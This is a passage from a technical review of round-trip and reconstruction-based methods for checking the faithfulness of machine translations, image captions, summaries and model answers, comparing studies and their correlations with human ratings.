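The ranking is also less reliable when the gap between systems is smaller. If B's translations deserved 79.5 instead of 75, even a test of 1,000 sentences would put A first only 71% of the time. When Moon and colleagues kept only the best few systems for a language pair, the correlations generally fell towards zero or below. Their highest correlations mostly came from languages where the systems differed widely in quality. A correlation of 0.95 across 22 systems is therefore weak evidence that the method can separate the top two.

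### Testing the copying explanation

Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, tested whether copying caused the early results. They studied a simpler form of copying than Somers had described. Older statistical systems left unknown words untranslated, so an English word such as "reclassified" could appear unchanged in the German output. This lowers the forward score but raises the round-trip score, because the word returns to English intact.

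Zhuo and colleagues built statistical translation systems for six language directions and ran them twice, once copying unknown words and once deleting them. The Pearson correlation between forward and round-trip BLEU was between −0.90 and −1.00 when the systems copied unknown words, and between 0.99 and 1.00 when they deleted them.

The true effect is probably smaller. Kendall's correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, ranged from −0.40 to 0.20 with copying and from 0.20 to 1.00 without it. For French to English with copying, Kendall's correlation was positive while Pearson's was −1.00, which suggests that a few extreme scores dominated the Pearson correlations. Still, both measures rose in all six directions when the copying stopped. Neural systems, which had replaced the statistical ones by then, copied about half as many words, and most of those were names that are the same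 in both languages.

Zhuo and colleagues then fitted a linear formula to predict a system's forward score from its round-trip scores. On systems and languages not used to fit it, the predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.80 or higher. These tests covered many language pairs at once, some much easier than others. Within narrower groups of languages, the correlation was sometimes much lower, in one case 0.22.

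The starting language also made a large difference. Zhuo and colleagues tried to predict how well five systems translated English into Chinese, using round trips that started with either English or Chinese text. The correlation was 0.19 when they started with English and 0.80 when they started with Chinese. Across ten language pairs, the average was 0.58 for round trips that started in the source language and 0.86 for those that started in the target language. Starting in the target language presumably works better because the round trip then ends with a translation from source to target, which is the step whose quality they wanted to predict. A faithfulness check has to start from the source, so the lower correlations are the relevant ones.

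Nearly all these results compare automatic scores with each other. In the one experiment with human ratings, Zhuo and colleagues compared the round trip, sentence by sentence, with COMET-QE, a direct check trained on human ratings. The table gives the Pearson correlations with the human ratings.

| | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip scores combined | 0.44 | 0.22 |
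| COMET-QE | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Both together | 0.67 | 0.48 |

The direct check was clearly better, and the round trip added only a little to it. Two years earlier, Moon and colleagues had found that the round trip did better, but they compared it with a direct check that was not trained to predict human ratings.

Zhuo and colleagues also proposed a defence against systems that score well by copying. In a competition, each system's translations go through every competitor's back-translator as well as its own, and the system's score is the average. They tried this with three to five ordinary systems and two statistical systems that copied words. The averaged scores singled out the two copiers in every trial, while scores from each system's own back-translator never did. However, as in the worked example, averaging only helps with errors that the back-translators don't share.

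### Current language models

The studies above tested dedicated translation systems, but general-purpose language models have since overtaken most of these. Skorobogat and colleagues built a benchmark for language models called Lost in Translation. A model translates each of 200 English texts through eight different chains of four languages, such as Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and back into English at the end of each chain. A judge deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, and the model's score is the percentage of texts that keep at least 80 points.

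Scores on the chains differ sharply between models. Gemini 3 Flash scored 97% on three chains of widely used languages. On two chains with languages such as Hausa and Guarani, it scored 59% and the next-best model scored 32%. Each text goes through five translations, so the scores don't show which one failed.

Skorobogat and colleagues tested whether round-trip scores match what people want, using simpler round trips that each went through one of seven languages. They compared the scores with ratings from LMArena, a website where users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.94. Two widely used multilingual benchmarks, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge, had slightly negative correlations with the same ratings.

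The comparison covered only three models, each with and without extended reasoning, for a total of six items to rank. With six items, a Spearman correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings were identical except for one swapped pair of neighbours. A second swapped pair would have reduced it to 0.89. Skorobogat and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and present the correlation as a contrast with the other benchmarks, not as a standalone test.

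LMArena users vote on answers to all kinds of questions, so their ratings reflect helpfulness and style as well as command of the language. The correlation supports using round trips to rank models by their general ability in a language, but it provides little evidence about whether a particular translation is faithful.

To address Somers's objection, Skorobogat and colleagues tested models on 60 further sentences containing idioms, ambiguous words, shifts between formal and casual language, and other features that might make a round trip misleading. The ranking of 22 models on these sentences had a correlation of 0.95 with their ranking on the main benchmark. Skorobogat and colleagues concluded that current models largely overcome the classical criticisms.

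However, these sentences were also scored by round trip. If a model translates an idiom word for word and the idiom comes back intact, the sentence counts as a success in both sets of scores. The matching rankings show that the benchmark gives stable results on difficult sentences, but not that the intermediate translations were correct.

Skorobogat and colleagues also read some of the translations and found that stronger models often preserved awkward wording when translating back instead of correcting it. This somewhat eases the concern that the back-translator will repair errors. But it adds to the concern about literal copying, because a back-translator that keeps to the literal wording is more likely to turn a word-for-word translation of "raining cats and dogs" back into the English idiom.

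In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) translated English sentences into one other language and back, using 100 sentences and 29 other languages. The same model did both translations, each in a separate request. Three small language models then scored how much of the original meaning survived, from 1 to 5. For most sentences, they also received a written statement of the meaning the translation had to preserve, so an idiom that came back in plain words could get full marks.

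Burkert and colleagues checked these scores against human judgement more thoroughly than the other studies of language models did. Three professional linguists rated 300 round trips in 12 languages without seeing the models' scores. The linguists' average ratings correlated with the models' average scores at 0.78, and the correlation was about the same for widely used and rarely used languages. Individual linguists agreed with one another at about 0.71. The sample contained equal numbers of round trips from each part of the scale, whereas most ordinary round trips score near the top. A wider spread of quality usually raises a correlation, although Burkert and colleagues call this a more stringent test.

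The linguists saw the original English and the returned English, but not the translation in between. Their ratings therefore validate the judge models' comparison of the two English texts, but not the round-trip check as a whole. If a model mistranslated a sentence into Finnish and then corrected the error when translating it back, the linguists and the judge models would all give the returned sentence a 5.

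Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the two directions can cancel, and that their scores can't show in which direction a failure occurred. German averaged 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1 and Fijian 0.29, but the Fijian score could mean that models write Fijian badly, read it badly, or both. High scores can also be ambiguous. When they looked for harder sentences, they found that idioms were reconstructed almost perfectly. The models may have translated the idioms well, or they may have translated them word for word in both directions.

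Burkert and colleagues defend the method by citing correlations reported by Aiken and Park and by Skorobogat and colleagues, but neither study used human ratings of the forward translations that a round trip is meant to check. Moon and colleagues did use such ratings, as did Zhuo and colleagues in their last comparison. However, both studies tested older systems and reported correlations, not the share of bad translations that pass the check.

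Burkert and colleagues kept all the intermediate translations, so readers of Finnish or Fijian could rate a sample and count the sentences that scored 5 but contain an error. Another way to count such false passes is to plant known errors in translations and see which the check misses.

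## Image captions checked by regenerating the image

Faithfulness is easier to rate for captions than for translations, because anyone can look at a photograph and read its caption. Several studies have therefore compared round-trip scores with ratings of the captions themselves, which most translation studies did not do. The scores agree with the ratings only somewhat more often than chance, and the image model causes many of the errors.

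A text-to-image model redraws the photograph from the caption alone. This model is frozen, so it does not adapt to the captioning model. A comparator then checks the new image against the original photograph. It may compare features of the whole image, detected objects, or answers to questions about each picture.

### Why researchers compare two images

CLIPScore is the best-known way to compare a caption directly with a photograph. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into vectors (lists of numbers). CLIP learned from captioned pictures to produce vectors that point in similar directions for a picture and its caption. CLIPScore is based on the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so a smaller angle gives a higher score.

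CLIP places images in one region of the vector space and texts in another, a separation researchers call the *modality gap*. As a result, a photograph can be closer to an unrelated photograph than to its own caption. Cui and colleagues avoid the gap by generating an image from the caption and comparing it with the original image.

The gap between CLIP's image and text vectors probably isn't the whole problem. If it were the same for every pair, it would lower all the scores without changing their order. CLIP also compresses a whole caption into one vector, which can lose details such as the number of dogs or who stands on the left. Comparing two pictures by their CLIP vectors has the same weakness, so it helps to compare individual objects as well.

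CAMScore, a method built by Cui and colleagues, pairs objects in the photograph with objects in the picture redrawn from the caption, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity. It then compares the positions and depths of the paired objects. An object in the photograph that has no partner receives the maximum penalty. Cui and colleagues describe no such penalty for extra objects in the redrawn picture, so a cat invented by the caption would have to lower the score in some other way, such as by changing the features of the whole image.

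CAMScore was tested on three collections of human ratings. Flickr8k-Expert has about 17,000 expert ratings on a scale from 1 to 4, Flickr8k-CF has 145,000 yes-or-no judgements from crowdworkers, and Composite has 12,000 captions rated from 1 to 5. The table gives the Kendall correlation between each metric's scores and the human ratings. PAC-S is CLIPScore with further training, and SPICE compares the caption with captions written by people.

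| | Flickr8k-Expert | Flickr8k-CF | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMScore | 0.548 | 0.375 | 0.534 |
| CAMScore without the pixel comparison | 0.539 | 0.356 | 0.512 |
| CAMScore without whole-image features | 0.432 | 0.247 | 0.351 |
| PAC-S | 0.539 | 0.360 | 0.515 |
| CLIPScore | 0.511 | 0.344 | 0.498 |
| SPICE | 0.517 | 0.244 | 0.388 |

CAMScore had the highest correlation on all three, but its lead was small. Even removing the pixel comparison, its least important part, eliminated its lead over PAC-S. CAMScore also used human ratings to learn how to weight its comparisons, whereas CLIPScore used none.

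These ratings provide little evidence about subtle errors. People wrote the captions in the two Flickr8k collections, and a retrieval system paired them with photographs, so a bad caption often describes a different scene. A fourth collection, Pascal-50S, records which of two captions people prefer. When one of the captions belonged to another photograph, CAMScore chose correctly 99.6% of the time, and CLIPScore, which doesn't generate an image, did so 99.3% of the time. When captioning models had written both captions, CAMScore agreed with the majority 77.4% of the time and CLIPScore 72.0%.

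CAMScore can also rate the wrong caption higher when the image is not a photograph. For a drawing of sweets, people gave "a doodle of various sweets" 0.89 and "a photo of various sweets" 0.42. CAMScore gave the same captions 0.52 and 0.58, because its object detector failed on the drawing.

### Tracing a mismatch to a word

ESREAL, the system from Kim and colleagues that searches both pictures for the caption's phrases, penalizes individual words instead of giving the caption a single score, so it shows which parts to correct. In their worked example, the caption mentions an elderly man, a guide dog, a red traffic light and yellow taxis. The detector finds taxis only in the redrawn picture, so "taxis" receives the full penalty of −1. The word "light" receives −0.6 because the traffic light is green in the photograph and red in the redrawn picture, which makes the two regions look different.

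For positions, the system draws an arrow from one object to the other in each picture and measures the angle θ between the two arrows. The penalty is

(cos θ − 1) / 2

which is 0 when the arrows point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The word "left" in the example receives −0.2, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. Two pictures can differ by that much and both fit the word "left", so a small penalty of this kind is weak evidence of an error.

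To test the penalties, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 add errors to human-written descriptions. ESREAL penalized the altered description more than the original in 78% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and the figure rose when ESREAL generated more images from each caption. The test did not measure how often the penalty fell on the word that was wrong.

GPT-4 also worked without seeing the photographs. One example in its instructions adds a sports car to a description of people riding horses on a beach. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) warns that errors planted this way are often implausible or easy to spot from the text alone. Captioning models' own errors tend to be more plausible, such as a nonexistent clock on a bedroom wall, so the 78% may not apply to them.

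Asking a model directly about an object takes much less computation than regenerating the image. *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this on captions that LLaVA-1.5, a small model, wrote for 500 photographs. Of these captions, 49.0% mentioned an object that wasn't there. The researchers asked the same model about each invented object, for example "Is there a clock in the image?", and deleted the object if the model answered no. This reduced the share of captions with an invented object to 36.0%. The reported figures imply that it removed about two in five of the invented objects. Since the researchers asked only about objects they already knew to be invented, the test doesn't show how many real objects the model would also have answered no to.

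### Raw scores and a model trained on them

In *Cycle Consistency as Reward*, Bahng, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested how well the plain round-trip score ranks detailed captions. They generated an image from each caption with Stable Diffusion 3 and compared it with the photograph using DreamSim, a network designed to match human judgements of visual similarity.

They then used these scores to train a *reward model*, a network that rates outputs. Eleven captioning models described about 7,600 photographs, which gave 398,000 pairs of captions. In each pair, the better caption was the one whose redrawn picture was more similar to the photograph. The reward model learned to predict the better caption from the photograph and the two captions. A second version also learned from round trips that started with text.

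The table gives the share of caption pairs on which each method agreed with the labels. Bahng and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs each from RLHF-V and POVID, whose labels they describe as human preferences. The labels in DetailCaps-4870 are average scores from three AI models.

| | RLHF-V | POVID | DetailCaps-4870 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw round-trip score | 58.6% | 61.2% | 56.5% |
| Reward model, caption pairs only | 63.9% | 65.6% | 58.0% |
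| Reward model, both directions | 66.5% | 63.8% | 60.5% |
| GPT-4o | 61.3% | 60.0% | not reported |
| CLIPScore | not reported | not reported | 51.7% |

The raw score did about as well as GPT-4o, which was itself far from reliable. On DetailCaps-4870 the raw score beat CLIPScore, but the labels came from three AI models that were in effect checking the captions directly. That benchmark therefore can't show that a round trip is better than a direct check by a strong model.

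A model trained on a noisy score can be more accurate than the score itself. Suppose the round trip gives the faithful caption the higher score in 58% of pairs, and its mistakes on different photographs are unrelated. In 1,000 pairs where one caption mentions an object that isn't in the photograph, the faithful caption will score higher about 580 times. The chance that it scores higher in fewer than half is below one in a million. A model trained on these pairs can therefore learn to rate captions lower for invented objects. It can then apply that rule to a new photograph, where a single round trip would have a 42% chance of giving the wrong answer.

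Averaging several redrawings of the same caption doesn't have this effect. When Bahng and colleagues tried it, the improvement levelled off at about five redrawings, well short of the reward model. As with translation scores, averaging removes random differences but not a mistake that all the redrawings share. In one of their examples, a description fits a photograph of a red bird better than one of a blue bird, but the image model draws a typical bird in the centre of the picture, which looks more like the blue bird's photograph. Further redrawings would probably look much the same. The reward model, which had learned from thousands of other photographs, chose the red bird.

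The amount of training data made a large difference, as this explanation predicts. Trained on only 1,000 photographs, the reward model reached 52.9% on DetailCaps-4870, below the raw score. Some of its ability probably also came from BLIP, the image-and-text network its training started from.

A reward model can still learn any consistent preference in the check. When Bahng and colleagues summarised the same human descriptions at lengths from 5 to 100 words, the scores from both reward models in the table rose with length much more strongly than CLIPScore did. Once trained, the reward model rates the photograph and caption together without regenerating the image, so its accuracy is that of a direct check. Bahng and colleagues also tuned captioning models on their preference data, much as *CycleCap* does with the round-trip score itself.

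### From text to image and back

The same check can run in the other direction to test a text-to-image model. The prompt is the source, the picture is the output, and a captioning model is the reconstructor. Bahng and colleagues captioned each picture with LLaVA-1.5 and scored the caption against the prompt. The raw scores agreed with human preferences on 54.5% to 60.5% of pairs in three collections. On GenAI-Bench, where people rated how well pictures matched their prompts, the raw score reached 52.5%. VQAScore, a direct check in which a model answers whether the picture shows what the prompt describes, reached 64.1%.

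The captioning model can cause the check to reject a faithful picture or accept a flawed one. In one of Bahng and colleagues' examples, it invented details about a faithful picture, which the check then rejected. The check accepts a flawed picture when the caption leaves out the flaw. If a prompt asks for a dog on a sofa and the picture shows a dog with five legs, the caption "a dog on a sofa" still matches the prompt perfectly.

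*How Do Inpainting Artifacts Propagate to Language?* (2026) used image models to fill in missing parts of pictures, with results that ranged from nearly perfect to badly damaged, and then captioned the completed pictures. For X-rays and for pictures based on GTZAN, a music collection, the captions of clean and heavily corrupted versions were nearly identical. A check that relied on those captions would have missed the damage.

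### Details that image models lose

Image models have improved quickly, but one test suggests they still lose some kinds of detail. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions*, used Qwen-Image to generate images from captions written by 13 captioning models. A judge model then answered questions about each original image while looking only at the regenerated one. The table compares the judge's scores on the regenerated images with its scores on the originals, using the best captioning model for each type of question.

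| Type of question | Original image | Redrawn image |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 65.8 | 61.0 |
| Mathematics and diagrams | 33.4 | 30.1 |
| Reading text in the image | 61.4 | 41.5 |
| Locating an object | 36.5 | 23.7 |

The first three rows give the percentage of correct answers. The last row measures how much the area the judge marks overlaps the object's actual location. A true caption rarely gives exact positions, and an image model may mirror the scene, so much of the loss in that row would be a false alarm in a faithfulness check.

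The loss of text is harder to explain. The caption may have left out the words on a shop sign, Qwen-Image may have garbled them, or the judge may have misread them. Giving the judge the caption instead of the picture would help separate these causes, and Tang and colleagues list this among the tests still to do.

High scores can be just as hard to interpret. With images redrawn from the captions of Show and Tell, an early captioning model, the judge scored 84% on questions that asked for an explanation of the scene, compared with 90% with the originals. Most of those answers must have been easy to guess. On mathematical questions, which include counting, the judge scored 44.9% with the originals and 45.2% with the best redrawn images. Redrawing can't have added information about the original, but Tang and colleagues note that a simplified picture may be easier for the judge to read.

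Regenerating the image is also a weak way to check whether a caption correctly describes who does what to whom. Winoground is a set of 400 puzzles, each with two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order, like "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog". Bahng and colleagues' raw score identified the right caption for both pictures in 29.0% of the puzzles, compared with 25% for guessing. VQAScore, a direct check, succeeded in 58.5%. Bahng and colleagues used an image model from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

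Regenerating the image can't reveal errors in any part of a caption that falls beyond the image model's input limit. Stable Diffusion 3, as Bahng and colleagues used it, accepts at most 77 tokens (words or parts of words), so they limited their captions to that length. CLIPScore has the same limit, which makes it unreliable for long captions, according to *MONET* (2026). Many newer image models accept 512 tokens or more.

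### Familiar objects and chance variation

Image models tend to draw something more familiar when a caption is unusual, and captioning models make a similar mistake when they describe pictures. *Saying the Unsaid* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a game of telephone, in which a system repeatedly draws a picture from a description and then describes the picture. In the paper's examples, a captioning model mistook a cow for a pig, and an image model drew a balloon instead of a cherry.

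Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o and the image model DALL-E 3 and found that even a single object disappeared or turned into something else in 26.4% of five-round games, or about 6% per round if the risk was constant. They then tested 400 pairs of objects on systems from three companies. A pair's survival rate in one system had a correlation of about 0.5 with its survival rate in another, so switching to another company's image model would remove only some of these errors.

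The choice of image model also changes the scores. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Remote Sensing Image Captions Beyond Metric Biases*, applied the round trip to aerial photographs. They used each image model to pick the best of ten captions and score it. The average winning score was 71.7 out of 100 with Text2Earth, 74.9 with FLUX.1, 78.1 with the largest FLUX.2 model they tried, and 80.4 with Z-Image. With a pass threshold of 75, the average score would fall just short with FLUX.1 but pass with that FLUX.2 model.

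Small changes can matter even when the image model stays the same. Tang and colleagues found that most captioning models scored 4 to 6 points lower when captions were limited to 200 words than when they were limited to 100 or 300. This drop has no obvious explanation, and it is larger than the differences between most of the models they were ranking.

Chen and colleagues generated every image from the same random noise, so a caption always produced the same image. This makes a score repeatable but not necessarily accurate, because the chosen noise may suit one caption better than another. Two captions with the same meaning can also produce different images.

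### Many pictures for one true caption

The caption "a dog asleep on a sofa" fits both a white terrier and a black Labrador, so its score can fall just because the image model draws the other dog. A longer caption that gives the right colours but adds a cat that isn't in the original might well score higher. A score for the whole picture therefore combines how much the caption includes with whether it is true.

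Human ratings of captions often mix accuracy with completeness and detail. Chen and colleagues had researchers rank captions of aerial photographs on all three. Their round-trip score had a Kendall correlation of 0.29 with the rankings, compared with 0.26 for CLIPScore, but some of this agreement may arise because detailed captions tend to do well on both the score and the rankings.

Another of their tests isolated errors better. They had a language model write two versions of each accurate caption, one that reworded it without changing the meaning and one that kept most of the wording but introduced a mistake, such as a wrong object or position. The round trip gave the faithful versions an average score of 80.2 and the incorrect ones 77.5. CLIPScore rated the incorrect versions slightly higher, at 74.9 versus 74.0.

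The round-trip score changed in the expected direction, but the 2.7-point gap is smaller than the 3.1-point difference between FLUX.1 and the largest FLUX.2 model. Chen and colleagues reported only averages, so it is unclear how many of the individual errors lowered the score.

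## Summaries and answers checked against their source

A caption can cover most of what a photograph shows, but a good summary leaves out most of its source on purpose. Take this short made-up article:

> Hartwell's council voted to replace the footbridge over the River Lenn. Engineers closed the old bridge last winter after they found rust in its supports. The new bridge will be steel and will cost £2 million. The county will pay half. Walkers must use the road bridge until the new one opens.

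Suppose a model summarises the article as "Hartwell will build a £2 million steel footbridge, which will open on 3 May." The article gives no opening date, so that detail is unsupported. A model rebuilding the article from the summary would have to guess at the rust, the county's share and the detour, whether or not the summary gave a date.

Researchers have checked summaries by asking questions about them or by measuring how much they help a model predict the article's words. To check an answer, they have rebuilt the question from it.

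### Questions written from the summary

In QAGS, the question method of Wang and colleagues, every question has a name or noun phrase from the summary as its answer. For the Hartwell summary, the result might look like this:

| Question | Answer from the summary | Answer from the article | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which town will build a footbridge? | Hartwell | Hartwell | 1 |
| How much will the footbridge cost? | £2 million | £2 million | 1 |
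| What material will the footbridge be? | steel | steel | 1 |
| When will the footbridge open? | 3 May | no answer | 0 |

The average is 0.75, and the last row points to the error. Without the date, the summary would score 1.

QAGS is closer to a direct check broken into small questions than to a reconstruction, because the model that answers the questions reads the article itself. It shares with the round trip only the idea of going back to the source and comparing two things of the same kind.

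In 2020 Wang and colleagues had crowdworkers judge each sentence of 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 239 summaries from XSUM, a collection of one-sentence summaries that heavily reword the article. QAGS correlated with these judgements at 0.55 on the first set and 0.17 on the second, compared with 0.30 and 0.13 for the best word-overlap measures. A stronger question-answering model did not raise the correlation, but on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, increasing the number of questions from five to fifty raised it from 0.42 to 0.58.

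To cover omissions as well, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, added questions written from the source. Their coverage score is

Σ W(q) · P(q) / Σ W(q)

where W(q) is the estimated importance of question q and P(q) is the model's confidence that the summary contains an answer to it. Any answer counts. If the Hartwell summary gave the price as £3 million, the question about the cost would still count as answered, a weakness that Scialom and colleagues acknowledge. The questions written from the summary have to catch that error.

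QuestEval then takes the harmonic mean of the two scores. Suppose the article yields four equally important questions, about the cost, the material, the reason for the closure and who pays half. The Hartwell summary answers two of them, so its coverage is 0.5 and its combined score is 0.60. Deleting the false date raises the combined score to 0.67. But if the summary keeps the date and also mentions the rust, it might match one more question on each side and score 0.77, which is higher than the score of the shorter, entirely true summary.

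The correlations with human ratings of factual consistency show the same effect. SummEval contains summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, along with three experts' ratings of those summaries.

| | SummEval | XSUM |
|---|---|---|
| QAGS | 0.204 | 0.175 |
| QuestEval, both sets of questions | 0.420 | 0.290 |
| QuestEval, questions from the summary only | 0.465 | 0.327 |
| QuestEval, questions from the source only | 0.305 | 0.139 |

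The source questions made the score worse for faithfulness. QAGS also did far worse on SummEval than in Wang and colleagues' test on articles from the same newspapers. Scialom and colleagues used their own implementation and different summaries, and either could explain the drop, but the drop is still a reason not to rely on any single correlation.

### Predicting the source with the summary's help

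Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and Bohannon (2020), in *Fill in the BLANC*, had a model reconstruct the source, but only a few words at a time. Their method, BLANC, hides up to one word in six in a sentence of the source and has BERT, a language model trained to fill such gaps, predict the hidden words. It repeats this until it has hidden every word of at least four letters once. BERT makes each prediction twice, once with the summary in front of the sentence and once with a row of full stops of the same length. The score is the difference in accuracy, typically between 0 and 0.3.

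The Hartwell article has 34 words of four or more letters. Suppose BERT guesses 14 of them with only the full stops. A summary without the date might also help it guess "Hartwell's", "footbridge", "steel" and "million", for a score of 4/34, or 0.12. Adding "which will open on 3 May" might help BERT guess "opens" too, raising the score to 0.15. Nothing in the article corresponds to the date, so no hidden word tests it. The invented detail can lower the score only by misleading BERT about some other word.

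*Play the Shannon Game With Language Models*, by Egan, Vasilyev and Bohannon (2021), used probabilities instead of right and wrong guesses. It revived a game that Eduard Hovy and Chin-Yew Lin proposed in 1998, in which three people guess a document letter by letter. One sees the document, one sees a summary, and one sees neither. The player who saw neither sometimes needed more than three hours, so Egan and colleagues gave all three roles to GPT-2, an early language model.

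For a document D, they define I(D) as −log p(D), where p(D) is the probability the model assigns to the text. A text that the model finds surprising has a high I. With a summary S as a prompt, the surprise falls to I(D|S), and the score is

(I(D) − I(D|S)) / (I(D) − I(D|D))

The denominator is how much the document itself reduces the surprise. In their example, a news story about a whale's record migration had a surprise of 580 with no help, 482 with a good summary and 52 with the story itself, so the good summary scored 98/528, or 0.19. They also used the story's own words to write a false and nonsensical summary, in which a humpback "has told CNN mammals that Baja was a previous Pacific website". The surprise with that summary was 540, for a score of 0.08, about two-fifths of the good summary's score.

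Both methods therefore reward coverage more than truth, as expected from the earlier result that an added falsehood need not reduce mutual information. One symptom is that their scores correlate more strongly with length than human ratings do. Across the 1,700 summaries in SummEval, the Shannon score had a correlation of 0.43 with summary length, compared with 0.09 for the experts' consistency ratings. Vasilyev and colleagues found a correlation of 0.75 between BLANC and summary length relative to the article, compared with 0.31 for people's ratings of overall quality.

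The main evidence on the other side is that the Shannon score ranked summarisation systems for consistency much as the experts did, with a Kendall correlation of 0.63. A 2020 follow-up, *Sensitivity of BLANC to human-scored qualities of text summaries*, also argues that a well-tuned BLANC is about as sensitive as a human annotator to almost every quality. But in the same SummEval comparison, the average length of the passages a summary copies from the article correlated with consistency at 0.65. Systems that copy tend to be accurate, and their summaries also help a model predict the article, so a score can rank systems well without detecting any falsehood. The two teams' validation tests used shuffled words, random sentences and summaries of the wrong article, all of which reduce coverage, but none of the tests added one false detail to a good summary.

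The idea is still used for training. *SUMONE* (2026) hides blocks of an AI agent's history and rewards a summariser when its summary helps another model restore them.

### Rebuilding the question from the answer

An answer usually contains enough information to recover a short question, so full reconstruction is realistic here. In *InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024), a model first answers a question after seeing a few example question-answer pairs. The method then reverses each pair so that the answer comes first, and one or more models each make five attempts to write the question that the new answer seems to fit. The system converts the original question and the reconstructions into vectors and flags the answer if the average cosine similarity between the original and the reconstructions is below 0.91.

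This check catches a wrong answer when that answer belongs to a different question. If a model asked for the cast of one film lists the cast of another, the reconstructor will name the other film. But a reconstructor that reads the Hartwell summary will probably write "What will Hartwell build, and when will it open?" whether the date is 3 May, 9 August or any other day. The question specifies the kind of information the answer must contain but not the information itself, so the check will probably miss a wrong date.

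Yehuda and colleagues tested questions about film casts, books and capital cities. They had no source document, so they labeled answers by whether they were true, not whether a text supported them. They report the *AUROC*, the chance that the check scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. When three models did the reconstruction, the AUROC for film casts was between 0.82 and 0.87, depending on which model had answered. SelfCheckGPT, which repeats the same question and checks the answers for disagreement, scored 0.78 to 0.82. Yehuda and colleagues noticed that its repeated answers often contained the same mistake.

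On questions about capital cities, the AUROC was at least 0.95, but simply comparing the answer's vector with the question's did about as well, so the wrong answers must have been easy to spot.

They also describe answers that added one invented actor to an otherwise correct cast. The reconstructor still named the right film, so the check missed the error. Their test barely measured this weakness, because it counted a cast as wrong only if its overlap with the true cast was below 80%. An answer with ten correct actors and one invented one has an overlap of 10/11, or 91%, so it would count as correct. The invented date in the Hartwell summary is a similarly small error.

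The method has performed about as well as other methods that need no training. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested it on seven benchmarks with answers from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. Its average AUROC was 0.707, compared with 0.697 for semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers. *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency* (2025) uses a rebuilt question as only one of three signals.

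In *RCoT*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to arithmetic word problems. ChatGPT solved a problem step by step and then rebuilt the problem from its own solution. It split both versions of the problem into lists of conditions, checked each condition against the other list, and revised the solution if it found a difference. In one case, the problem gave the weight of each box as 15 pounds, but the solution used 16, a figure the problem didn't support.

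Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 79.0% to 82.0%. The comparison step made a large difference. When ChatGPT compared the two problems as whole texts, accuracy fell to 74.2%, worse than with no check. Xue and colleagues then examined 100 problems that ChatGPT had got wrong and counted how often the method found the reason:

| Error in the solution | Found | Total |
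|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a condition | 5 | 6 |
| Invented or changed a condition | 16 | 31 |
| Misread the question | 5 | 8 |
| Calculation, logic and other errors | 0 | 55 |

The zero in the last row follows from the design. If a solution says that 40 window ledges hold 2 plants each but multiplies them to get 90, the rebuilt problem will still have 40 ledges with 2 plants each. It will match the original, so the wrong answer will pass.

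### Comparisons on labelled summaries

For summaries, the main alternatives to these methods are two kinds of direct check. An *entailment model* is a network trained to decide whether one text follows from another, and a *judge model* is a general language model instructed to look for unsupported claims. In 2020 the question method did slightly better than entailment models. QAGS picked the faithful sentence in 72.1% of 373 pairs of summary sentences, one faithful and one not, and the best entailment model did so in 70.0%.

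By 2025, judge models were outperforming the other two approaches. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) tested all three against human labels on English summaries from six domains. FineSurE, a judging method run on GPT-4o, performed best in four of them, ahead of two entailment models and a newer question method, QAFactEval. The choice of judge matters, though. *Rating Roulette* (2025) compared three judges with older entailment models on SummaC, a group of labelled datasets. Qwen 3 was clearly better than the entailment models overall, DeepSeek-R1 was about equal to them, and Llama 3.1 was far worse.

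Harder tests leave more room for error. *FaithBench* (2024) collected summaries by ten language models, with human labels for unsupported content, and the detectors of the time were right only about half the time. That was partly by design, because its creators chose articles on which detectors disagreed. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) later tried judge models on the same summaries, with a prompt that included people's annotations of other summaries of the same article. These are their balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful summaries:

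| Judge | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 60.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72 billion parameters) | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 84.0% |

An ordinary judge has no such annotations, so these figures are probably optimistic for models of that generation, though current models are stronger. Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels, which is why *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) had people review the cases where a judge model and the benchmark disagreed.

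Direct checks can also require less computation. A judge model needs one request, while QAGS with its usual settings needs 20 questions and 40 answers for each summary, and RCoT used about 1,800 tokens per problem, roughly ten times as many as a single solution. According to *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), MiniCheck, an entailment model with 770 million parameters, matches GPT-4's accuracy on a large collection of labelled claims at about one four-hundredth of the cost. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a checker with 1 billion parameters whose accuracy rose by 20.6 percentage points when it wrote a short explanation before its verdict.

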